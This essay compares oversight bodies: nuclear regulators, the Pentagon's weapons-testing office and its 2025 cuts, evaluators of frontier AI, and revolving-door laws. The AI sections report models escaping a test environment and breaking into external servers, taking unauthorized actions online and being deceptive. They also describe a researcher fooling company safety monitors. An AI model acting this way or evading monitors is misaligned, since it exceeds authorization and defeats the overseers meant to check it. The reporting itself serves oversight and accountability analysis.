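In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission both to promote nuclear power and to license reactors. A 1957 study for the commission estimated that a severe accident might kill 3,400 people. When scientists updated it in the mid-1960s for larger reactors, the figure rose to as many as 45,000. The commission did not publish the update until 1973, when critics threatened to sue. Because the commission wanted reactors built, it had an interest in withholding the higher figure. Publishing the figures might well have misled people, though, since both described a near-worst case and left out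 how unlikely it was.

Around 1970, small-scale experiments in Idaho raised doubts about reactors' emergency cooling systems, because much of the water never reached the simulated core. The Atomic Energy Commission held public hearings from 1972, and engineers from its own laboratories testified that they were less confident in the systems than the commission was. Alvin Weinberg, who directed the Oak Ridge laboratory, also pressed for more work on safety. He later wrote that Representative Chet Holifield, a leader of the congressional committee on atomic energy, suggested that someone so worried about reactor safety should leave the field. The commission forced Weinberg out as director in 1973.

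Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in October 1974, partly for safety reasons and partly to reorganize energy policy after the 1973 oil embargo. It gave licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and promotion to another agency that later became part of the Energy Department. But after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission found that the old promotional outlook still influenced the new regulator, which had inherited much of its staff from the Atomic Energy Commission.

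### How the Pentagon's tester became independent

Congress could not split the Pentagon in the same way, because testing weapons requires soldiers, ranges and secret data that only the military has. In 1983 it instead created an independent Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) within the department. The Senate approved the office by 91 votes to 5, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The Project On Government Oversight traces the vote to the M16 rifle's malfunctions and the early failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun.

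The law protects the director. The president nominates a civilian, the Senate confirms the choice, and a president who fires the director must tell Congress why. The director answers to the Secretary of Defense rather than to the Army, Navy or Air Force, whose weapons the office judges. The services still run the trials, but the director approves their plans for major programs and has a right to their data. A contractor's employees may not take part in the trials unless they would do the same job in combat.

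Each year the director sends a report to the Secretary and to Congress at the same time. The Secretary can add comments but cannot hold it back. The law also requires a public version. Before a major weapon goes into full production, the director must tell the Secretary and Congress whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. This requirement applies to programs expected to cost more than $525 million to develop, in 2020 dollars, or more than $3 billion to buy, according to *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025).

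Unlike the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can refuse a license, DOT&E cannot stop a program, as Bertrand points out in *Hegseth gutted Pentagon office that said it would oversee testing*. Its influence depends on officials and members of Congress reading its reports and acting on them.

### Its record, and the charge of delay

The first director, Jack Krings, did not take office until 1985, and the Sergeant York was his first big test. He reported that the gun did not work well enough in combat conditions, and Weinberger canceled it within months. Krings brought expertise from industry, as a former test pilot for the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas, and still gave an unwelcome verdict on a contractor's weapon.

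The office's most serious warning may have been about the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. One crashed during operational testing in April 2000, killing 19 Marines. That November the director, Philip Coyle, judged the Osprey unsuitable for service because it was too unreliable and too hard to maintain. Another crashed in December and killed four more. Weeks later the Marine Corps removed the commander of the Osprey training squadron because he was accused of ordering mechanics to falsify maintenance records. The Pentagon put off full production, the makers redesigned parts of the aircraft, and the Osprey passed a second round of tests in 2005.

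The law gives the director a say before full production, but by then the government may already have bought many weapons, as it had with the F-35. Legislators who want an evaluator's opinion to matter would have to require it before most of the money is spent.

The office's standards can also be too narrow. In October 2001 it reported that the Predator drone was neither effective nor suitable, partly because it performed poorly in bad weather. By then the Predator was proving very useful over Afghanistan, where commanders wanted a camera that could stay overhead for many hours and accepted the drone's faults. The testers had measured the drone correctly against its requirements, but those requirements poorly reflected its value.

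Many officers and contractors complain that DOT&E slows everything down. Defense Daily's *Gilmore* describes how the armed services committees, while reforming procurement, looked for people who could delay it and targeted DOT&E first. J. Michael Gilmore, then the director, replied that operational tests could not give up rigor to save time and money. GAO examined the complaint in 2015 and found few serious disputes between the office and the programs it oversaw, and only limited cost increases and delays.

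Some delay probably comes from testing too late, when faults are expensive to fix. In December 2025, GAO criticized the Pentagon's test policies for not consistently involving testers early, and made 13 recommendations. GAO reported that the department accepted seven in full and five in part. According to Warren's letter, the department had acted on none of them by August 2026. Earlier testing would address the complaint about speed without weakening the office, but it would require more testers.

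### The cuts of May 2025

On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing-oversight office to shrink from 94 people to 30 civilians and 15 service members (Defense One, *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office*). His order also ended all contractor support and put the office's senior executives on leave (Department of Defense, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, 2025). He predicted that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. Hegseth cited an internal review that had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions", and appointed Carroll Quade, a Navy testing official, as acting director.

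The Pentagon gives two arguments for the cuts. The first is that the services need new weapons faster, as Hegseth said. In November 2025 he extended the idea to all weapons buying, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Soldiers who wait years for a better weapon are also in danger, as the Predator's usefulness suggests. The second argument is that the services already run the tests and write the first evaluation, so the work is duplicated. A former senior defense official told Defense One that the cuts were therefore unlikely to make equipment less safe. The official thought a change in testing standards, which the order did not include, would be more worrying.

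The M16 and the Bradley weigh against the second argument, that outside testing duplicates work. In both cases a service's own testers ran the flawed trials, and outside testing is redundant only if the service's own tests are reliable.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on June 30, traces what happened to the office's authorized civilian jobs.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
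|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Counts of the original staff differ. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives GAO's figure for authorized civilian jobs as 126, but GAO's own breakdown lists 89. By either count, the office regained some jobs but remained far smaller than before. Cyber and space got most of their jobs back, while the land area, which presumably covers rifles and armored vehicles, has about a quarter of its former staff.

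GAO also found that the number of weapon programs under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. It had been between 237 and 266 in each of the four previous years. The cuts do not explain the whole drop, because some programs had finished testing, merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed its attention. Remaining staff still told GAO that they had more programs than they could handle, or programs in fields they did not know, such as electronic warfare. By GAO's breakdown, there were about three programs per civilian job before the cuts and nearly four in January 2026, even with the shorter list. That comparison leaves out contractors, whose loss probably made the real increase larger.

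Contractors at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center, managed the Pentagon's raw test data. When their contract stopped, the office's staff lost access to the data for about two months. The office had relied on an outside organization for information it needed, much as the F-35 program relies on Lockheed's technical data. GAO asked Congress to consider whether the Pentagon should have its own data store.

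The office also lost senior leaders. Its deputy directors had been senior executives, roughly equal in rank to two-star generals, and ordinary staff members now fill those roles in addition to their usual work. Someone who has to tell a general that a weapon does not work needs enough seniority to be listened to. GAO's interviewees said the executives had made the services take the office more seriously.

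A faster route for buying weapons may weaken oversight more than the staff cuts do. The "middle tier of acquisition" lets the services build prototypes and field weapons quickly while skipping many ordinary steps, and the law does not explicitly put it under the office's oversight. The office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programs, and by February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of about 110. Its staff told GAO that the services could use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. Restoring every job would not fix this unless Congress also extended the office's mandate to cover these programs.

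Congress has objected mildly to the cuts. The fiscal 2026 defense act requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its duties. A separate, nonbinding statement accompanying the spending bill praised the office for preventing "catastrophic failure" of weapons, Capaccio reported for Bloomberg. Lawmakers also told the office to report within 60 days on how the cuts had affected testing, but it had not done so by May 2026.

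### The reported link to Golden Dome

Golden Dome is President Trump's planned missile defense system for the United States. The Pentagon puts its cost at about $175 billion over three years, while outside estimates over two decades range from $1.2 trillion to $4.4 trillion. At the end of April 2025, the Pentagon's testing office told the rest of the department that it would oversee the program's tests. Days later, the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, asked for a meeting, Bertrand reported. The team's representatives seemed surprised that the law required much of the office's work. Musk's company SpaceX was competing for work on the project.

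Albon reported that several unnamed people familiar with the decision said frustration over Golden Dome had helped trigger the cuts, along with long-standing friction with the services. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, said the order appeared to be retaliation. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied this, saying the decision had "nothing to do with Golden Dome".

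The public evidence linking Golden Dome to the cuts consists of the timing and the anonymous accounts. No public document gives Golden Dome as a reason. The Pentagon told Warren in August 2025 that Musk's team had taken part in the review behind the cuts, which confirms the team's role but doesn't establish its motives. Musk's stake was a conflict of interest whatever the motive, because a weaker testing office could help any company that hoped to sell missile defenses.

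Oversight of Golden Dome may be difficult even with a full staff. It will probably include more than 100 separate programs, and some could escape mandatory review because they are small or use faster acquisition routes. A system can fail even if each part passes its tests, so the office would need to judge Golden Dome as a whole. DOT&E reports in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that it has taken the lead in coordinating such combined assessments across the services.

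The same report says the office kept its independence and wants to greatly reduce the separation between contractor, developer and operational tests. That would let testers find faults earlier, as GAO recommends. It would also make them rely more on data from the company whose product they are judging, and a smaller staff has less time to check it.

### The withdrawn reports

On July 30, 2026, the office removed links to 25 years of annual reports from its website, according to POGO. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, summarizing Bloomberg, says that the director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal. Readers now need a military identity card to read the reports. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) says a defense official explained the change by saying that foreign adversaries could use AI to assemble profiles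 of American weaknesses from the reports.

That concern has some merit, because AI makes it much easier to combine scattered details that reveal little on their own. The Pentagon acted on a similar concern after September 11, when it took its weapons test reports offline. Tom Christie, who then ran the Pentagon's testing office, described the thinking to the Center for Public Integrity as "why advertise that our weapons don't work". He favored putting the reports back online and noted that the law already allows a classified version for sensitive findings.

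Removing the old reports also protects very little, since any interested government has had years to copy them. POGO found that anyone with the exact address could still open many of them on August 17, and it published its own archive. Federal law requires the Pentagon to write an unclassified version and to post reports to Congress online, so POGO thinks the withdrawal is probably illegal. It would be worse if the office stopped publishing new reports. Congress could still read them, but voters, journalists and outside engineers could no longer check whether the people deciding to buy a weapon had been told about its faults.

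### What is not yet known about harm

GAO found a greater risk that weapons will reach troops with "undocumented" faults, but it did not identify a weapon that had. Nobody outside the Pentagon has shown that the cuts have injured anyone or let a bad weapon into service, and the office says its evaluations remain rigorous.

It is also too early to expect such evidence. The Army changed the M16's powder in 1964, and Congress did not establish the consequences until 1967, in the middle of a war. The XM7, the first wholly new standard rifle the Army has fielded since the M16 family, may eventually provide some evidence. POGO found that the office had dropped the XM7's operational testing from its oversight list by July 31, 2025, though the annual report for that fiscal year still has a chapter on the rifle. If the XM7 serves well, that would support, but not prove, the Pentagon's view that the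 services can test their own weapons. If it fails, investigators will need to find out whether an independent tester would have caught the fault, and they may have fewer records to work from.

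## How independent are the checks on AI safety?

Federal law gives the Pentagon's testing office the right to see weapons data and to report directly to Congress, but the people who judge whether frontier AI models are safe have neither right. Some of these people work on the AI companies' own safety teams. Others work for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, or the UK AI Security Institute, which test models for their governments. Private evaluators, of which METR is the best known, also test models and examine the companies' claims about them.

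| Body | Who pays | Who grants access | Who decides what to publish | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety teams | The company | The company | The company | Only if the company's leaders agree |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | US government | Companies, voluntarily | The center, within confidentiality terms | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government | Companies, voluntarily | The institute | No |
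| METR | Donors | Companies, voluntarily | METR, though companies can often remove secrets | No |

Outsiders need a company's permission to test an unreleased model. They don't need permission to test open-weight models, so both governments can examine China's best open models more freely than America's best closed ones.

Neither the British nor the American AI safety institute has regulatory powers, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024). When the paper appeared, the British institute had about £100 million to spend until 2030, while the American one had $10 million and about a dozen staff. The US government can block a model by other means, as it did with its June 2026 export controls on two Anthropic models, but political officials made that decision, not the testers.

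### Tests inside the companies

Company safety teams see the most, and their findings can stop a release. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). According to The Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. As far as outsiders can tell, the internal check worked, even though it meant giving up a planned launch.

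A company can weaken such a check by reorganizing the team or rewriting the rules. OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, to which it had promised 20 percent of its computing power, in May 2024 and disbanded a successor in February 2026, according to The Next Web. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding that team and said senior researchers in each area now reported to Jain, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra about a month after the disputed change, so the company could evidently still act on bad results.

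Anthropic has loosened its own rules too. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. Critics say the latest version drops a promise to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot show that the risks are under control. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Company teams do sometimes publish embarrassing findings. In August Anthropic disclosed that its filters against bioweapons requests had been off in 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The company also downgraded its February verdict on its safeguards.

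But Anthropic has also given Congress a misleading account. Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests after a testing partner mistakenly connected them to the internet. Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from this explanation, and Amodei conceded that the company could have handled it better. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed the incidents to poor security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Whether or not Anthropic intended it, the letter clearly gave lawmakers a distorted account that reflected better on the company's product.

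### The OpenAI dismissals

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information.

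The researchers disagree. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate an incident in July. A group of OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believes the company fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

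OpenAI did not say what information the researchers had mishandled, so outsiders cannot judge between the accounts. Both could be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something useful. METR had published its report on the incident in late August, and nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI interfered with it. The case therefore shows only how an evaluation could be distorted. METR depends on employees to explain what it is looking at, and they now have reason to worry about what they tell it.

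### The two government institutes

The US center began as the US AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025. In May 2026 it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first. President Biden had ordered AI companies to share safety test results with the government, but Trump scrapped that order on his first day back in office (CGTN, 2026).

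Testing is now voluntary. *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) describes a framework that officials discussed with the largest AI companies in August. A company may submit a model up to 30 days before release, and the threshold for which models should be tested is classified. Smaller AI companies complained that they could not see the rules, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). Officials may have good reasons for secrecy, since a precise threshold could tell an adversary which abilities worry them. But large companies that discuss secret rules with officials have an advantage over competitors, and the public cannot tell whether the government has applied the rules evenly.

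The center does not buy weapons or run wars, so it is more independent of the military than a Pentagon office would be. But the Commerce Department promotes American industry, which gives the center a milder version of the Atomic Energy Commission's problem. No public evidence shows that the center has softened a result.

The British institute has done more to show its independence. On August 4 it reported that Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions online during one of its own tests, for which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. The report was awkward for both Anthropic and the institute.

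On December 1 the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). Both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The institute disclosed that a setup error had given the models extra access at the start, that nobody was defending the network, and that it had switched off the models' safeguards. The tests therefore measured the models' capabilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get them to do.

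The institute said its results supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber risk, the company's highest level. The results don't show what would happen if the institute contradicted a company that could deny it access to the next model. They also came out after GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic is the best evidence on private evaluators, because METR has repeatedly criticized the company while relying on it for access. In May METR found that a February report by Anthropic did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of AI automating research. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change the public version as a result.

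The next review concerned misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic claimed that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that known misalignment would probably do little harm, and that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely. If it was wrong about the last point, it thought its safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

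METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on October 20. Its best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. METR's agreement is much less reassuring than it first appears, because the models' limits are disappearing quickly and METR could have no grounds to accept the same argument next year.

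METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and they led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The two versions also differed on automated research. The public version said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, thought that was more likely too high than too low, and considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

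These distortions are modest, and each public statement may have been defensible, but readers still got a more reassuring picture than Anthropic's own staff had. Readers learned this only because an outsider had read both versions.

METR's independence also depends on the terms of its access. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or removed any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. For the November assessment of AI's effect on research speed, METR had far more access and the right to disclose any redactions. The redactions were extensive, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Greater access can reduce the evidence available to the public, because the evaluator sees more secrets that the company wants to protect.

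Six METR staff members have had nearly the same access as Anthropic's risk team since October 15, with company computers and desks, and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

Access of this kind has already found problems that a company missed. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records for break-ins and found three. While gathering files for METR, Anthropic's staff found a fourth in records the search had overlooked, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic then searched 481 million records and found no others as serious. Earlier in the year, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. In its June progress report, METR (2026)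 said the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, so current models would find the trick much harder.

Critics still doubt that METR can be a real check. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to the people it judges, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a company would normally be barred from auditing it. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority.

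Gyges is right about METR's lack of power, but the reviews count against the idea that its staff are too friendly to criticize Anthropic. In both reviews of the August report, METR faulted the reasoning or the warning threshold but agreed that the risk was low. An honest evaluator would agree if the risk was low, but so would one that was reluctant to report a higher risk. An evaluator's independence will matter most when it thinks a profitable model is dangerous, and METR has yet to face that test.

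A company can also decline to take part. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI joined METR's pilot study of the AI agents they use internally, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). xAI, which also sells to the Pentagon, did not take part.

### Does defense work weaken safety limits?

AI companies train models to refuse certain requests, such as help with making weapons. In September, The Intercept published a contract document in which the Pentagon sought a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". The military has a reasonable complaint, since a model that will not discuss explosives is little use to a bomb disposal team. But the same training stops a model from fulfilling requests its developer considers too dangerous to fulfil for anyone, and the document is too heavily redacted to show whether the clause made any exceptions.

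OpenAI and the Pentagon say the clause was not in the final contract. OpenAI's spokesperson said the document was probably an early draft, that the company had rejected the wording, and that the department had agreed to remove it. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and nothing it received was labeled a draft. Both sides had signed a separate paper on February 6 agreeing to a version with the same number, P00003. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, but hours later told the reporters to disregard this because the department needed more time to look into it.

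The document is good evidence that the Pentagon asked for fewer refusals, but not that OpenAI agreed. Releasing the signed contract would settle whether it did. By designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the Pentagon showed that it will punish a supplier for keeping limits on how the military may use a model. Together, the two cases show pressure on what models will do for military customers.

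Nobody has shown that defense work changed the result of a safety test. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra while it had agreements with the Pentagon, and its defense revenue is so small that competition for ordinary customers probably puts more pressure on its testers. The greater danger may be that no outside evaluator tests the military versions. Evaluators such as METR study the models that companies release or use internally, and a special version on a classified network could behave differently. The US center could test one if its staff had security clearances and the Pentagon let a civilian agency judge a tool it wanted.

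### The accord's outside auditors

The White House accord set no dates for its controls and audits, but on December 3 the six companies that signed it agreed to some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those dates.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
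| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors check compliance |

The commitments remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could meet the December date by signing a contract with an auditor, even if the audit had not begun.

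The government has its own conflict of interest. The task force that oversees the accord adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). It then told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and one of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, and both men's agencies use the models. An auditor who reports a serious fault may be delivering bad news to officials who want the product, as the Army's testers did.

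In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic proposes that auditors should have expertise in testing frontier models, hold no shares in the company, and not depend on it financially or operationally. Its own choices show how hard this standard is to apply. Besides METR, it is working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and Accenture, a consulting firm that also helps clients adopt Claude. Accenture may do excellent work, but it has a commercial reason to want Claude to do well.

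Even an auditor with no financial ties can be a poor check if the company chooses it. Suppose any honest auditor assigned by someone else has a 60 percent chance of objecting to a borderline model. If the company can instead sound out three honest auditors and hire whichever seems most favorable, the hired auditor objects only when all three would, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 22 percent of the time. An independent board committee could reduce this problem by choosing the auditor, and a government or industry fund that assigned and paid auditors would reduce it further.

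The auditor would also need the right to publish its conclusions, including unfavorable ones, and access that the company could not withdraw in response. Otherwise, the company could remove an auditor who objected, and the public might never learn why.

Auditors also need standards to audit against. Accountants can check a company's books against detailed rules, but the accord leaves "minimum internal standards" to each company. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of "auditing" AI safety because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish their evidence so that many researchers can debate it and work out a good standard.

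Anthropic objects that some of the evidence would help people misuse its models and that some is commercially sensitive. The first reason is much stronger than the second. An auditor could be required to state which reason applied to each redaction, so that readers would at least know whether a result was withheld to protect the public or the company's lead.

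## Do limits on job moves and financial interests work?

An auditor who owns no shares in an AI company may still hope to work for one, and so may the official who reads the audit or signs the contract. US law limits what officials may do for a company after they leave government and tries to keep them out of decisions that affect their own finances.

### What the rules forbid

Five rules matter most to people who buy or evaluate weapons and AI. Two are Sections 207 and 208 of the federal criminal code. The fiscal 2018 defense act added limits for senior Pentagon officials.

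| Rule | Whom it covers | What it forbids | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 207 | Former officials | Ever representing a company to the government on a contract they worked on; for senior officials, any lobbying of their old agency for a year or more | Taking the job and giving advice behind the scenes |
| Procurement Integrity Act | Officials with key roles in contracts over $10 million | Accepting pay from that contractor for one year | Working for a division that makes different products |
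| Fiscal 2018 defense act | Former generals, admirals and civilians of equal rank | Lobbying the Pentagon for one or two years, or helping others prepare to | Taking the job |
| Section 208 | Serving officials | Working on matters that affect their own finances or those of a company they are negotiating with for a job | Doing so with a waiver |
| Organizational conflict of interest rule | Companies | For example, supplying a system after writing its specifications | Going ahead if officials accept a plan to limit the conflict |

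Section 207 is weaker than it sounds because it mostly bans contact with the government. A former official can join a contractor the day after leaving office, plan its approach to the old agency and tell a colleague whom to call. Critics call this the "strategic consulting" loophole. In *Slowing the Federal Revolving Door*, a paper for the advocacy group Public Citizen, Holman and Esser count 13 states that have closed it by also banning the work behind the contacts. The 2018 defense limits also ban this work for senior officers, but they borrow their definitions from the Lobbying Disclosure Act, so they don't cover the briefings that AI companies must give the Pentagon under contract.

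The Procurement Integrity Act is the only one of these laws that keeps an official from taking the job itself. It also requires officials to report job offers from bidders and either refuse them or step aside from the procurement. POGO complained in 2004 that the Act's exception for jobs in a contractor's other divisions had helped Darleen Druyun move to Boeing.

The organizational conflict rule also covers companies that evaluate their own products or hold inside information that competitors lack. Congress ordered an update in 2022, officials proposed one in January 2025, and the Trump administration then began rewriting the whole purchasing regulation. That regulation does not automatically apply to other transaction agreements, the contract type the Pentagon used for OpenAI in 2025. Congress has, however, extended the Procurement Integrity Act to the ones the Pentagon uses for prototypes.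 An official who awarded one of these prototype agreements may therefore have to wait a year before joining the company. But the company can both advise the Pentagon on adopting AI and sell it AI, unless officials write a safeguard into the agreement.

### Staff who keep their pay down

Section 207's one-year lobbying ban applies to civilian officials whose basic pay is at least 86.5 percent of a set executive salary, a cutoff of a little under $200,000. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) uses this cutoff to test whether officials think about their next job while still in government. If they do, an unusual number should earn just below the cutoff.

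Federal payroll records from 2004 to 2021 show clusters of employees paid just below the cutoff at 35 agencies. At those agencies, about 31 percent of staff gave up about $11,000 in pay to stay below it. These employees had earned more promotions and bigger bonuses than their colleagues until they got close to the cutoff, when they began accepting fewer promotions and smaller raises.

The clusters seem to come from the ban rather than from something else, such as quirks in the federal pay scale. The Securities and Exchange Commission was exempt from the ban until 2013, and its staff clustered below the cutoff only after the exemption ended. Clustering also increased at agencies that gained new powers under the Dodd-Frank financial reform of 2010, which presumably made their staff more valuable to industry.

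The agencies with clusters also imposed 51 percent fewer paperwork rules than other agencies, which fits the idea that officials go easy on future employers. This evidence is weaker, because agencies whose staff attract outside offers may regulate less for other reasons. Kalmenovitz and colleagues acknowledge this and take no position on whether lighter regulation is good for the public.

They then built a model of officials' career choices to estimate the effects of changing the rules. Removing the restrictions would increase leniency toward industry by 1.3 percent, worth $457 million a year to companies, and increase recruitment by 0.1 percent. Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), a business school's summary of an earlier version, put the increase in leniency at almost 3 percent and its value at $340 million. In that version, doubling the restrictions would cut leniency by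 2 percent and recruitment by 0.14 percent. The estimates changed a lot between versions, so their rough size is more trustworthy than any single number. Both versions suggest that a short ban on contacts does some good and reduces recruitment only slightly. The model also predicts that a longer ban would lead more people to keep their pay under the cutoff.

The Honest Leadership and Open Government Act of 2007 strengthened a one-year ban on former congressional staff contacting their old colleagues, but the ban covers only those who earned at least 75 percent of a member's salary, or $130,500 since 2009. In *Sorting for K Street*, Wirsching found that staff clustered just below that figure once the law took effect, especially those who worked for committees or in the Senate, whose connections are worth more to lobbying firms. One staffer reportedly turned down a raise, saying "I don't want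 to get this extra lobbying ban". Staff who moved below the cutoff raised their chance of becoming a lobbyist right after leaving by about two percentage points, compared with an average of 1.5 percent a year. They also brought in more revenue in their first year as lobbyists than former staff whom the ban covered.

An earlier study by Cain and Drutman (2014) was more favorable to the 2007 law, finding that staff above the cutoff became less likely to turn to lobbying than staff earning slightly less. Wirsching's results suggest that this comparison may mislead. For example, there might be 100 staff above the cutoff and 100 just below it, with ten in each group planning to become lobbyists. If five of the ten in the higher group take a small pay cut to get below it, then 5 of 95 covered staff become lobbyists, against 15 of 105 in the lower group. The law would appear to have cut the rate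 of lobbying by nearly two thirds, although the same 20 people became lobbyists.

People can also avoid a rule by choosing when to leave. Senators' cooling-off period doubled to two years in January 2008. According to Holman and Esser, Senator Trent Lott resigned on December 18, 2007, so he had to wait only one year.

### What state laws changed

State revolving door laws allow a better test because states adopted them at different times, so researchers can compare states before and after adoption. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection*, by Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, does this for state legislators from 1968 to 2022. By December 2025, forty states had such laws.

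The laws did slow the revolving door. Before the laws passed, 6.1 percent of departing legislators registered as lobbyists within a year and 9.4 percent within two years. The laws cut these shares by 3.9 and 5.4 percentage points, more than half in each case. Legislators cannot avoid the laws by taking a pay cut, since they apply to everyone who holds the office. That probably explains much of the difference from the congressional results, although a ban can also lead people to do the same work without registering.

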